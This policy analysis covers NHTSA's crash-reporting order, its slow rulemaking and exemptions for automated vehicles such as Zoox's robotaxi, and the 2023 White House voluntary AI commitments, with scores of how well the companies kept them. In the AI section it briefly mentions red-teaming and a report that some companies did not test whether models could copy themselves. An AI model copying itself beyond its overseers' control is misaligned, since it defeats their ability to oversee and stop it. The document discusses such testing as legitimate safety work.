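NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying that the definition covers information from any source, not only the car. This does not answer the objection, because the definition covers only information that a company has received. A carmaker that has arranged to receive very little information can leave a fatal crash unreported without breaking the order. The problem is smaller for driverless taxis, whose operators run the fleet themselves and usually have detailed recordings.

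### What the public figures leave out

Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so nobody can work out a crash rate from the reports alone.

NHTSA considers the lack of mileage data acceptable because it designed the order to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and it can ask for mileage when it investigates. An investigator does not need a crash rate to see that a car should not have driven into a gate. But anyone who wants to know whether automated vehicles crash less than human drivers, or whether a company is improving, does need one, and a regulator deciding what level of safety to require would want that information too.

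According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the totals may also count a crash more than once because two companies can report it, and under earlier versions of the order some companies mistook driver assistance for automated driving or the reverse. NHTSA also expects far more reports than its published counts suggest. At the pace of late 2025, a year would bring about 950 crashes involving automated driving systems, but NHTSA based its May 2026 paperwork estimate on 5,425. Rapid growth in driverless fleets could account for some of the difference.

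Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a report from the public: the system's version, whether the vehicle was within the conditions it was designed for, and any part of the written narrative that they mark as confidential. NHTSA sees the full text and keeps the marked parts private until its chief counsel rules on the request. These redactions matter to the public because the narrative is where a reader would look for an event like the dragging in San Francisco. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential.

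### The 2025 amendment

NHTSA amended the order in April 2025 as part of a new framework for automated vehicles, effective 16 June. According to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*, NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the amendment and a wider exemption programme would let manufacturers "develop faster and spend less time on unnecessary process".

NHTSA no longer requires companies to file a report for a month without crashes, update a report when nothing has changed, or repeat what another company has already reported. Reports of the most serious crashes are now due within five days instead of one. NHTSA estimates that the paperwork will take 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319.

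The amendment also ended the requirement to report driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was a towed vehicle. For automated driving systems, it dropped crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated one and caused no more than $1,000 of damage, unless a more serious result makes them reportable. NHTSA said it had learned from thousands of reports which kinds of crashes seldom led to follow-up, and that most crashes covered by earlier versions of the order remain reportable.

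When NHTSA asked for comments on the order in 2026, it declined requests to collect more information, including reports of near misses. It acknowledged that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash even when stopped, but considered minor collisions less likely to provide useful information. Companies must still report such a crash if it injures someone or sets off an airbag.

NHTSA kept the reporting category that mattered most in the Waymo case. Companies must still report any crash in which an automated car hits an object, such as a gate, however small the damage. But NHTSA has lost some evidence of faulty braking. An automated car that brakes for no reason may be hit gently from behind, and the company need not report the crash if the repair costs $800. One such crash means little, but thirty from the same company could reveal a problem with its braking. NHTSA has not published how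 many of the reports it stopped requiring were of this kind, or whether any contributed to an investigation, so outsiders cannot check its judgement.

The amendment also makes trends harder to interpret, because a fall in reports after June 2025 could come from the new criteria. NHTSA declined to change the 30-second limit partly to avoid a similar problem, since a change could make reports difficult to compare with earlier ones.

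### Writing the order into regulation

The current order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it. The agency plans to make its requirements permanent through a rule, but progress has been slow. Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, a law firm alert, said that the agency would publish a proposal that November. The alert apparently predates the 2025 amendment, because it gives the order's expiry date as April 2026, and its November target has passed. In July 2026, Sidley still listed the proposal as planned, and NHTSA said it was developing one.

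The order also needs a current paperwork approval, which the White House granted for three years on 6 March 2023. On 4 March 2026 NHTSA announced that it would seek an extension, but by late May it was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed. People generally do not have to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number, so a company accused of reporting late might argue that it had no duty to report during the gap. Companies seem to have kept reporting anyway, since NHTSA's published files run to 15 May.

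If the order expired before a rule replaced it, companies would still have to tell NHTSA about safety defects they had identified, and the agency could still investigate crashes it read about. But it would no longer regularly receive reports of crashes that nobody has yet traced to a defect. NHTSA could prevent this by reissuing the order, if its leadership in 2028 wanted to. A rule would be much harder for a later administration to drop, and it could cover every company of a certain kind instead of those on a list that NHTSA has to keep up to date.

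### The four tests

The order has probably made some vehicles safer, because recalls change the vehicles themselves. The seven recalls since June 2025 are better evidence of a safety benefit than anything the self-assessments produced. It is unknown how many of them would have happened without the order. Manufacturers already had a legal duty to fix defects, and complaints or news stories might have exposed some of the same defects later. A closer estimate would require NHTSA to name the seven recalls and say how it first learned of each defect.

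The order clearly gave the regulator useful information. The regulator receives reports within days, in a common format, and says they have informed numerous investigations. The reports are much more useful for finding a fault in one company's system than for measuring how safe the technology is. They are weakest for driver assistance in privately owned cars, where a fatal crash can go unreported for weeks.

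Little evidence suggests that the order has delayed a safety standard. NHTSA refused to write a rule on automatic emergency braking partly because of the carmakers' pledge, but it has not used crash reporting as a reason to forgo a standard for automated driving. Five years of reporting have not led to such a standard either. The rule most closely related to the order would only make the reporting permanent, and NHTSA has not yet proposed it.

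NHTSA has amended the order three times in four years. The latest amendment took effect less than eight weeks after it was signed, without requiring a rulemaking. An administration that wanted fewer reports could just as easily narrow the order again or let it expire. Turning the order into a regulation would protect the reporting from that, but if the rule repeated problems such as the missing mileage or the definition of notice, they would take longer to fix.

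## Announced vehicle rules and interim exemption guidance since 2020

NHTSA has announced plans for many rules on automated vehicles since 2020, including one that would make its crash-reporting order permanent. Companies would like to design vehicles around these announcements, but the agency's dates are a poor guide to when a rule will appear. The agency has been fairly quick to propose removing old requirements but has made little progress on the safety standard for driving systems, which would matter most.

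### Late rules

In two laws passed in 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered NHTSA to make 22 substantive rules. By April 2022 the agency had finished six, all of them late, according to *Traffic Safety* (2022), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The delays ranged from about five months to nearly six years. Of the other 16 rules, NHTSA had proposed seven, begun work on six and not started three.

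Technical work caused some of the delay. NHTSA had to develop a new crash procedure and a new dummy for a side-impact test of child car seats. Other rules lost the support of the agency's leaders. NHTSA quickly proposed that manufacturers notify owners of recalls electronically as well as by post, but more than five years later it had not issued the rule. Officials told GAO that priorities had shifted and that the Takata airbag recall had taken up staff time. Of the 47 rulemakings that NHTSA began between autumn 2017 and autumn 2020, 42 were deregulatory.

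The agency's own count looks better. NHTSA (2024) told Congress that by December 2024 it had completed 38 of the 57 rulemakings required by the same two laws and a third from 2021, up from 32 a year earlier. This count is not comparable with GAO's, which left out minor changes and rules that involved no real policy decision. NHTSA (2024) had also planned to publish a proposal of some kind within a year for each of the eleven rules still outstanding under the 2021 law. By December it had finished only one of them, though it may have proposed others.

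NHTSA partly credited extra resources from the 2021 law for its faster work. But the agency reportedly had 554 active employees in January 2026, down 30 percent from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

Compliance dates can change even after a rule is final. In early 2025 NHTSA required carmakers to improve seat-belt reminders for front seats by September 2026 and install them for rear seats by September 2027. In April 2026, after manufacturers complained that they had too little time, the agency postponed both deadlines to September 2028, according to a review of the year's vehicle rules by the law firm Covington (2026). In November 2026 it formally proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking standard by two years. That delay had been on its agenda since September 2025.

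### What a date on the agenda is worth

Each entry in the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of planned rules, gives the rule's current stage and usually a projected date for the next step. NHTSA has treated those dates loosely. For example, it first expected to publish its proposal for the child-seat test in May 2012, but later editions of the agenda moved the date to June 2013, then September, then December. The proposal appeared on 28 January 2014, 20 months after the first target.

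GAO found a likely cause. NHTSA must estimate a publication date when it first lists a rule, but in three of the five rulemakings GAO examined closely, staff had not scheduled the years of research and drafting that come before a proposal. The agency did schedule the review of finished drafts, allowing 20 days for the Secretary of Transportation and 30 for the White House budget office. NHTSA agreed to GAO's recommendation that it schedule the whole process.

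The list of rules can be as unreliable as the dates. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda* (2025) noted that the "Spring 2025" edition, published on 4 September 2025, revived a plan from earlier editions to consider which warning lights a car without driver controls needs. The edition also included a rule on research exemptions that NHTSA had first announced in 2020 and still had not proposed. The list can also omit rules that NHTSA goes on to propose. Chemical Facility Security News' *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026) pointed out that the September list did not include work on the brake standard, which NHTSA proposed to change in June 2026.

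An entry shows what the agency's current leaders want, which helps a company decide whom to lobby but is much less useful for deciding whether to invest. In the earlier example of a carmaker waiting for a rule, a 5 percent chance that the agency would abandon its announced scope was enough to make waiting the better choice, and a company that has watched NHTSA would probably put the chance higher.

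### The 2020 notice and AV STEP

In December 2020 NHTSA published an advance notice in which it asked how a federal safety framework could assess the way automated driving systems sense their surroundings, interpret them, plan a route through them and control the vehicle. The notice has not led to a proposed safety standard. In July 2026 the new agenda listed another planned advance notice, on "Performance Assessments" for automated driving systems, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), a law firm newsletter.

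In January 2025, days before a change of administration, NHTSA proposed a voluntary programme called the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program, or AV STEP. It would have let companies put their vehicles under NHTSA's evaluation and oversight, and would have created a new route to exemptions. The new administration did not advance the proposal, and NHTSA withdrew it on 26 June 2026.

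According to Covington, the agency explained that the programme had little support. Industry comments indicated that few companies would join, and safety advocates feared that a voluntary scheme would not be comprehensive enough. The lack of industry interest is understandable, since a developer whose cars already meet the vehicle standards can operate them without joining a programme. But the same two objections apply to the voluntary safety self-assessments, which NHTSA has kept even though fewer than half of known developers had filed one by 2024.

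The administration announced its own approach on 24 April 2025. The stated aims of this "AV Framework" are to keep current operations safe, remove unnecessary regulatory barriers and enable commercial use. It set no deadlines for new rules, but two parts took effect without a rulemaking. NHTSA shortened its crash-reporting order and opened its research exemptions to vehicles built in the United States, which had been ineligible. It made the second change by open letter, while the rule it had announced on the subject in 2020 was still unwritten.

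### Removing old requirements and writing a new one

On 4 September 2025, NHTSA announced three rulemakings for automated vehicles without manual controls. Its press release, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Advances AV Framework*, gave no target dates. The table shows how long those proposals took, as well as two others that were not part of the announcement. Most of the dates come from a notice NHTSA published on 31 July 2026.

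| Requirement | Announced | Proposed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display showing the selected gear | 4 September 2025 | 16 March 2026 | 6 months |
| Windscreen defrosters and wipers | 4 September 2025 | 16 March 2026 | 6 months |
| Lights | 4 September 2025 | October 2026 | Nearly 14 months |
| Label with tyre information | Not in the announcement | 1 April 2026 | Not applicable |
| Brakes | Not in the announcement | 26 June 2026 | Not applicable |

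NHTSA's quick proposals would drop the gear display and windscreen visibility requirements for cars with no driver, because nobody in them needs to see the gear or the road. The tyre label has to go on the "driver's side", which these cars lack, so NHTSA would put it on the left. The brake proposal would drop the requirement for a hand or foot control but keep the same stopping distances.

The lighting proposal took more than twice as long as the other two that NHTSA announced with it. Carter (2026) reports in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* that it also covers new equipment, including cyan lights for automated vehicles. The article describes Tesla as the only company with a car that has no steering wheel, but Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also has such a car.

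A proposal also comes only midway through the rulemaking process. NHTSA's last large update of this kind, which adapted its crash-protection standards to driverless vehicles, took from 2019 to 2022. Removing obsolete wording is faster. On 3 June 2026 the agency published 14 final rules that did this, about a year after proposing them.

Work on a performance standard for driving systems officially began on 10 March 2026. According to Sidley, the July agenda lists it at the "pre-rule stage", with no proposal imminent. NHTSA expects to identify the driving skills a system needs, devise tests for each, and choose measures to track safety on the road. In July, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather data for the standard. If the consortium runs its full term, it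 will finish in mid-2029, after the current presidential term ends. Sidley doubts that this administration will complete the standard.

The removals have therefore moved much faster, in good part for technical reasons. By law, a vehicle safety standard must be practicable and objective, and a manufacturer must be able to check its own vehicles against it. NHTSA can test whether a car stops within a set distance, but it is much harder to write a repeatable test of whether a car brakes when it should. The brake proposal explicitly excludes that question as a matter of driving-system performance.

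But NHTSA had known about this difficulty since at least 2020, and for most of the time since then it had no rulemaking under way to solve it. The current administration's requirement to revoke ten regulatory burdens for each significant new rule also favours removing requirements. The agenda classes the updates for driverless vehicles as deregulatory, so they may help offset a later performance standard.

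### Exemptions with terms that can change

A company that does not want to wait for these rules can apply for an exemption, which is NHTSA's permission to build or operate vehicles that do not meet every safety standard. One kind covers research and demonstrations. Between 2016 and 2025, NHTSA issued such exemptions for more than 460 imported automated vehicles. A company that wants to sell its vehicles or charge for rides needs a general exemption, often called a Part 555 exemption after the regulation that governs it. This allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. The applicant must establish one of four grounds:

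1. Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
2. The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a new safety feature that is at least as safe as the standard requires.
3. The exemption would make it easier to develop or field-test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
4. Compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle whose overall safety at least equals that of vehicles without an exemption.

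Applicants with automated vehicles have usually relied on at least one of the last three. NHTSA must publish the application, take public comments and publish its decision. It must also find that the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with the vehicle safety law.

In the past, NHTSA seldom attached conditions to a general exemption, and when it did, it fixed them for the life of the vehicles. This suited a car with an unusual headlamp, but an automated vehicle may start at low speed in one neighbourhood and later use different software to drive across a city. The agency had to anticipate such changes before approving an exemption, and it often asked applicants for more information. InsideEVs reports that Cruise, the former General Motors subsidiary, applied for an exemption for its Origin shuttle but never received one.

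In June 2025 NHTSA began dividing the terms of an exemption between two documents. The published decision contains a permanent condition that the vehicles remain under operational oversight, while a separate operational authorization sets detailed limits for the company and the current abilities of its system. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the exemption and can replace it later. For example, it might allow a fleet to drive only by day at first, add night driving after a good year, and withdraw it after a series of crashes at night. This lets the agency judge the vehicle as it is now without having to predict how it will develop.

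NHTSA's interim guidance accompanies this change. In it, the agency explains what information from applicants it finds most useful, how it reviews each of the four grounds and how it judges the public interest. A separate part covers automated vehicles. On 31 July 2026, after using the new approach for more than a year, NHTSA asked for comments on the guidance within 30 days and invited suggestions about the wider exemption process.

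### Zoox's robotaxi

NHTSA granted Zoox a general exemption under the new approach on the day it asked for those comments. Zoox makes a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, which it originally certified as meeting all federal standards. NHTSA began investigating that certification in 2022 and ended the investigation in August 2025, when it gave Zoox a demonstration exemption. Just Auto (2025) reported that Zoox had to remove or cover any statement that its vehicles fully complied. The demonstration exemption applied only to listed vehicles, and Zoox could not charge passengers.

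Zoox then applied for a general exemption. NHTSA (2025) acknowledged the application on 25 September and sent further questions, which the company answered in January. The public comment period ran from 11 March to 10 April 2026. Supporters included disability organizations and Mothers Against Drunk Driving, while critics included labour unions. NHTSA made its decision about ten months after acknowledging the application.

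NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox's vehicle until 31 July 2028 from parts of eight standards, which cover defrosters, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, windows and two aspects of protecting occupants in a crash. The agency granted the exemption on the ground that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years but cannot sell them to the public. It must report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, and its remote operators must be in the United States. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Carrier Management (2026) that the agency could "pull the exemption" over major safety issues.

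These conditions go well beyond wipers and brake pedals and let NHTSA supervise how the vehicle drives, for which it has no standard. But NHTSA can impose them only because Zoox needed an exemption. A robotaxi converted from an ordinary car, with its steering wheel still in place, can meet the existing standards and operate without such federal conditions, even if its software is worse, though it remains subject to crash reporting and recalls.

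NHTSA may also lose this power over vehicles like Zoox's. It has proposed or plans to change seven of the eight standards in the exemption, all except the one on windows. The agency expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes these changes. If that happens before a performance standard exists, companies could put purpose-built robotaxis on the road in unlimited numbers, without operational authorizations. This seems quite likely, because the changes are moving much faster than the performance standard. NHTSA could avoid the gap by delaying some of the changes until the performance standard is ready, though companies would then remain subject to rules that make little sense for their vehicles.

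### The United Nations regulation and Congress

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that harmonizes vehicle rules adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving systems. The United States, China, Japan and the European Union voted for it. The draft on which NHTSA had taken comments covered how the system drives, how it interacts with users and how the manufacturer tests it. It also required the manufacturer to have a safety management system, monitor its vehicles after launch and submit a "safety case", which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

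NHTSA calls the regulation the first unified global framework for driverless vehicles, but it is not yet law in the United States. Covington notes that the agency would first have to complete its own rulemaking and that, in welcoming the vote, it did not say how it planned to do so. A safety case may be hard to fit into that process because US standards must be objective, and someone has to judge whether a safety case is convincing. For now, American developers can learn more from the regulation about what foreign markets will require than about what NHTSA will require.

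Congress was considering several bills in mid-2026. The SELF DRIVE Act would direct NHTSA to write safety rules for automated vehicles and let developers remove manual controls. The Motor Vehicle Modernization Act would give NHTSA one year to decide on each exemption request, a deadline the agency would have met for Zoox. According to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026), an amended version would also make NHTSA schedule its rulemakings properly, as GAO had recommended. The BUILD America 250 Act cleared a House committee in late May, but its automation provisions cover commercial vehicles such as trucks, which another agency regulates.

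If Congress wrote NHTSA's plans into law, a later administration could not simply drop them, but the rules could still be late. Congress set deadlines for most of the 22 rules it ordered in 2012 and 2015, and NHTSA missed those deadlines.

### How companies responded

Companies responded most clearly to permission. Zoox applied for its general exemption within about three months after NHTSA promised to speed up the process. After the grant, Zoox planned to start charging for rides in Las Vegas the following month, according to Quartz (2026), although it still needed state permits to do so in California. Robomart has also applied for an exemption, for a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board.

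There is no comparable sign that a company has changed its driving software because NHTSA announced a performance standard, which is unsurprising because the agency has not said what the standard will require. Zoox had certified its vehicle without controls by 2022, so the 2025 announcements did not prompt that design. They mainly affected when the company could earn money from the vehicle.

### The four tests

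It is too early to say whether the announcements and exemptions have made vehicles safer. The proposals for driverless cars are meant to maintain the current level of safety, not raise it. Zoox's conditions could raise it, because NHTSA can restrict the fleet if the reports show a problem. Good evidence would be that dangerous stops per mile fell after the agency tightened an authorization in response to a run of them.

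By consulting on AV STEP before spending money on running the programme, NHTSA learned that commenters expected few companies to take part. Zoox's reports should add information about vehicles that stop where they shouldn't, which the crash-reporting order covers only if a crash results. But NHTSA cannot determine what to require of the whole industry from one company's reports on an unusual vehicle, and companies that need no exemption do not have to supply the same reports.

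A binding performance standard is hardly closer than it was in December 2020. The new approach to exemptions began only in 2025, so exemptions did not cause most of the delay, but they could add to it by making a standard less urgent. The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year gives exempted companies a strong reason to want the old requirements removed, but no similar reason to want a new standard.

NHTSA can revise its agenda very easily, so companies have little reason to rely on it. Operational authorizations are a better compromise because they bind the company today and the agency can still change them. In practice, NHTSA will probably find it easier to widen them than to narrow them. By 2028 Zoox could have up to 5,000 vehicles that depend on the exemption, and a company with that much at stake may well go to court, as PredictIt's affiliates did when their regulator withdrew its permission.

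## The 2023 White House commitments by AI companies

NHTSA could set conditions for Zoox's robotaxi because the company needed an exemption. In 2023, developers of general-purpose AI models didn't need permission from any US agency to release them, and the White House asked the companies for promises instead. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

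### What the companies promised

The table summarizes the White House's official text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). "Red-teaming" means trying to make a model misbehave. A model's "weights" are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Commitment | Most specific promise | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models | Use independent experts for major releases and cover five named areas of risk | Only if the company publishes what it tested |
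| 2. Share information about risks | Set up or join a forum | Membership, but not what members share |
| 3. Protect unreleased weights | Limit access to staff who need it, and watch for insiders who might leak them | Hardly |
| 4. Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | Offer bounties or prizes, or add AI to an existing scheme | Yes |
| 5. Identify AI-generated audio and images | Add a watermark or a record of origin, and provide a detection tool | Yes |
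| 6. Report publicly on models | Publish safety evaluations, limitations and test results for significant new models | Yes |
| 7. Research risks to society | None | No |
| 8. Use AI on society's greatest challenges | None | No |

Even the promises that outsiders can check set no minimum standard. The AI companies promised bounties without saying which flaws would qualify, and outside testing without saying how much there would be. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman said that a bounty scheme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply, in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a Transformer news report published a year after the pledge. The carmakers' pledge on automatic emergency braking, by contrast, specified a speed reduction, a share of vehicles and a deadline.

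In the July text, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any the industry had released, including OpenAI's GPT-4. On a strict reading, those commitments would not apply to a company that stayed slightly behind the leader. The September version instead applied them to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text set no end date or review date. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story, noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

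The number of signatures is weak evidence of new effort, because some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023 and opened a bug bounty scheme the next month. In 2021, Adobe and Microsoft helped found the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which writes a technical standard for recording where an image came from. Every company that sells access to a model also has a commercial reason to stop people stealing it.

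### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed check of the pledge. The researchers divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, two to seven per commitment, and took the wording of each from the commitments. They counted only evidence that the companies had released by 31 December 2024.

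In the study by Wang and colleagues, two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator, producing 480 pairs of scores. They agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the commitments left a lot of room for interpretation. The team cites the ambiguous wording as a main source of disagreement.

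| Signed | Scores (percent) |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, Amazon 67, Meta 67, Inflection 37 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53, Nvidia 50, Salesforce 50, Cohere 43, Adobe 37, Palantir 37, Scale AI 37, Stability AI 37 |
| July 2024 | Apple 13 |

The 16 companies scored 52 percent on average, according to the journal abstract. The first seven signers averaged 69 percent and the next eight about 43 percent. Apple, the remaining company, had only five months between signing and the cut-off date. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. None earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

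Half the companies got all four points for watermarking because their main models did not produce audio or images, which inflated the category's average to 92 percent. Leaving out those 32 points would lower the overall average only to about 49 percent, but Cohere's score would fall from 43 to 35.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points. One table in the study shows an average of 23 percent and only ten zeros because Palantir receives all three points by default for not developing frontier models. That default score is also most of the reason some versions of the study show an overall average of 53 percent.

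### From a promise to a score

For example, one of the three indicators for protecting weights concerns insider threats. The companies promised a "robust insider threat detection program", comparable to the protection they give their most valuable trade secrets. Such a programme might detect an employee copying a model's weights without a good reason. Wang and colleagues awarded the point if public documents showed that a company had a programme covering its models or AI services.

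Of the 16 companies, only Anthropic earned the point, apart from Palantir, which received it by default. Anthropic's safety policy indicates that it has an insider risk programme. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce scored zero because, although they sold related security services to customers, they had not clearly said that they protected their own models in this way. Google had not clearly indicated that a programme covered its Gemini models, and the researchers found no evidence of one at OpenAI.

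The score measures what companies disclose, because outsiders cannot find out whether Anthropic's programme is "robust" or as strong as its protection of other secrets. An excellent programme that a company kept quiet about would score zero. Google and Microsoft have a great deal worth stealing, so it would be surprising if neither monitored for insider threats. The 17 percent average is therefore good evidence that companies disclose little about how they guard their weights, but it cannot reliably show how well they do so.

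Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that each indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably say more without much risk. A government inspector could go further by reviewing the details in confidence.

### What the scores leave open

The sixth commitment, on public reporting, is the only one in which the companies promised to publish information. For the other commitments, a score of zero may mean that a company broke its promise or only that it did not describe what it had done.

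Some scores are also debatable. Google lost the point for red-teaming every named area of risk because its tests did not cover how a model interacts with other systems and uses tools. Anthropic earned the same point, although the stated reason covers only national security, biological and other weapons, and "trust and safety". Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for bounties based on a 2023 document, but Transformer reported in 2024 that OpenAI's bounty scheme excluded problems with its models.

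The study also has no measurements from before July 2023, so a company that had always tested its models would score the same as one that started because of the pledge. A few points clearly reflect older work. Salesforce's point for protecting children, for instance, rests on a 2019 document about an industry task force. To separate new efforts from old ones, the study recommends that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment. A similar report from just before the pledge would be even more useful.

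The evidence also ends in 2024. The study scored models such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the companies have since replaced.

### What changed after July 2023

Without a baseline, timing is the best available clue to whether the pledge changed what companies did. For external testing, some of the timing suggests it did not. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI each earned their point for external testing by taking part in a public red-teaming challenge in August 2023. The White House had announced the challenge in May, and it ended before any of the three signed.

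OpenAI set up a standing network of outside testers in September 2023, which is consistent with the White House pledge having had an effect. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to new models before and after release. The institute did not exist when the companies signed the pledge, and creating a government team that could do the testing probably mattered at least as much to these agreements as the companies' promise to be tested.

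The tests had gaps. *Transformer* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the pledge lists this risk. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, which might be a precursor to self-copying. *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week. The pledge does not set a minimum time for testing or, as Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, specify how the results should affect the decision to release a model.

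Companies did more about watermarking after the pledge. Google launched SynthID, an invisible watermark, in August 2023, though it must have begun developing it earlier. OpenAI and Amazon joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024. The companies whose models produce audio or images scored an average of about 84 percent on this commitment. But they also faced pressure from the 2024 elections in several large countries and from a law the European Union was adopting that requires companies to mark AI-generated content. The watermarking commitment did not cover text, so a company whose chatbot wrote unlabelled propaganda would not have broken it.

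The commitment matched soonest by action was to set up or join an industry forum for sharing safety practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after making the commitments. Five days is too short to plan an organization, so they had probably prepared it while negotiating the pledge. The White House may have prompted them to create the forum, or the companies may have asked the White House to include a plan they already had. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

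Ee and O'Brien suggest that White House support may have eased fears that competitors who shared safety information would break antitrust law. A pledge could plausibly help even companies that already wanted to cooperate in this way. But the forum's existence does not show how much information its members share. Wang and colleagues gave companies points for sharing information because they were members of the forum, and did not cite any specific warning that one company had passed to another.

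### The case for the pledge, and against it

Supporters saw the pledge as a quick and flexible start. Several people told Transformer that it let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action. The White House did move quickly, getting its first seven signatures within eight months of ChatGPT's release, when Congress had passed no law on the subject.

The argument that the commitments served as a prototype for formal rules is weaker. A regulator learns from a prototype by examining how it performs, and the White House set up no way to do this. Officials could have learned from the commitments that "robust" and "multi-faceted" are poor words to put in a rule, but academics worked this out instead, two years later. A short annual report from each company on the same set of questions would have made the argument much stronger.

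Some critics thought the pledge was taking the place of law. Grant Fergusson of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, told Transformer that companies had assembled "the trappings of really responsible AI development" without much of the follow-through. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a set of reactions from a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre, by contrast, called the pledge a valuable first step but said it had to lead to binding regulation.

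On the day of the pledge, the administration announced that it was preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again presented the commitments as something to do while the administration worked on regulation. By contrast, NHTSA later gave the carmakers' pledge as a reason not to write a rule.

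### A binding duty that lasted 15 months

President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Under the order, a company training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the weights, and the results of its red-team tests. Probably no model released by then had reached that threshold. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data.

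The order turned parts of the first and third commitments into a duty to report. It did not require companies to pass a test or meet any standard for securing their weights. But the reports could have given officials, in confidence, details of weight security that outsiders could not see. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

The department never finished that rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. Executive orders can create duties much faster than statutes, but the next president can revoke them just as quickly.

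The voluntary commitments outlasted the order. Wang and colleagues note that the new administration did not undo them, and by their terms they remain in effect until regulations replace them. But the officials who had negotiated them were gone, and the companies had less reason to expect a federal rule if they stopped complying.

### Attempts to override state laws

With no federal statute, states began to write their own AI laws, including some that require companies to publish safety frameworks. In May 2025 the House of Representatives responded by passing a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This went well beyond NHTSA's earlier advice that states should not turn its guidance into law. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

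President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. EPIC has opposed every such federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot cancel a state law by order. An agency can sometimes override one, but only with power that Congress has given it, and Congress has not passed a general AI law that grants this power.

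Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward the most detailed proposal in Congress on 4 June 2026. Their 269-page draft would block state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would also write existing federal AI programmes into law, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

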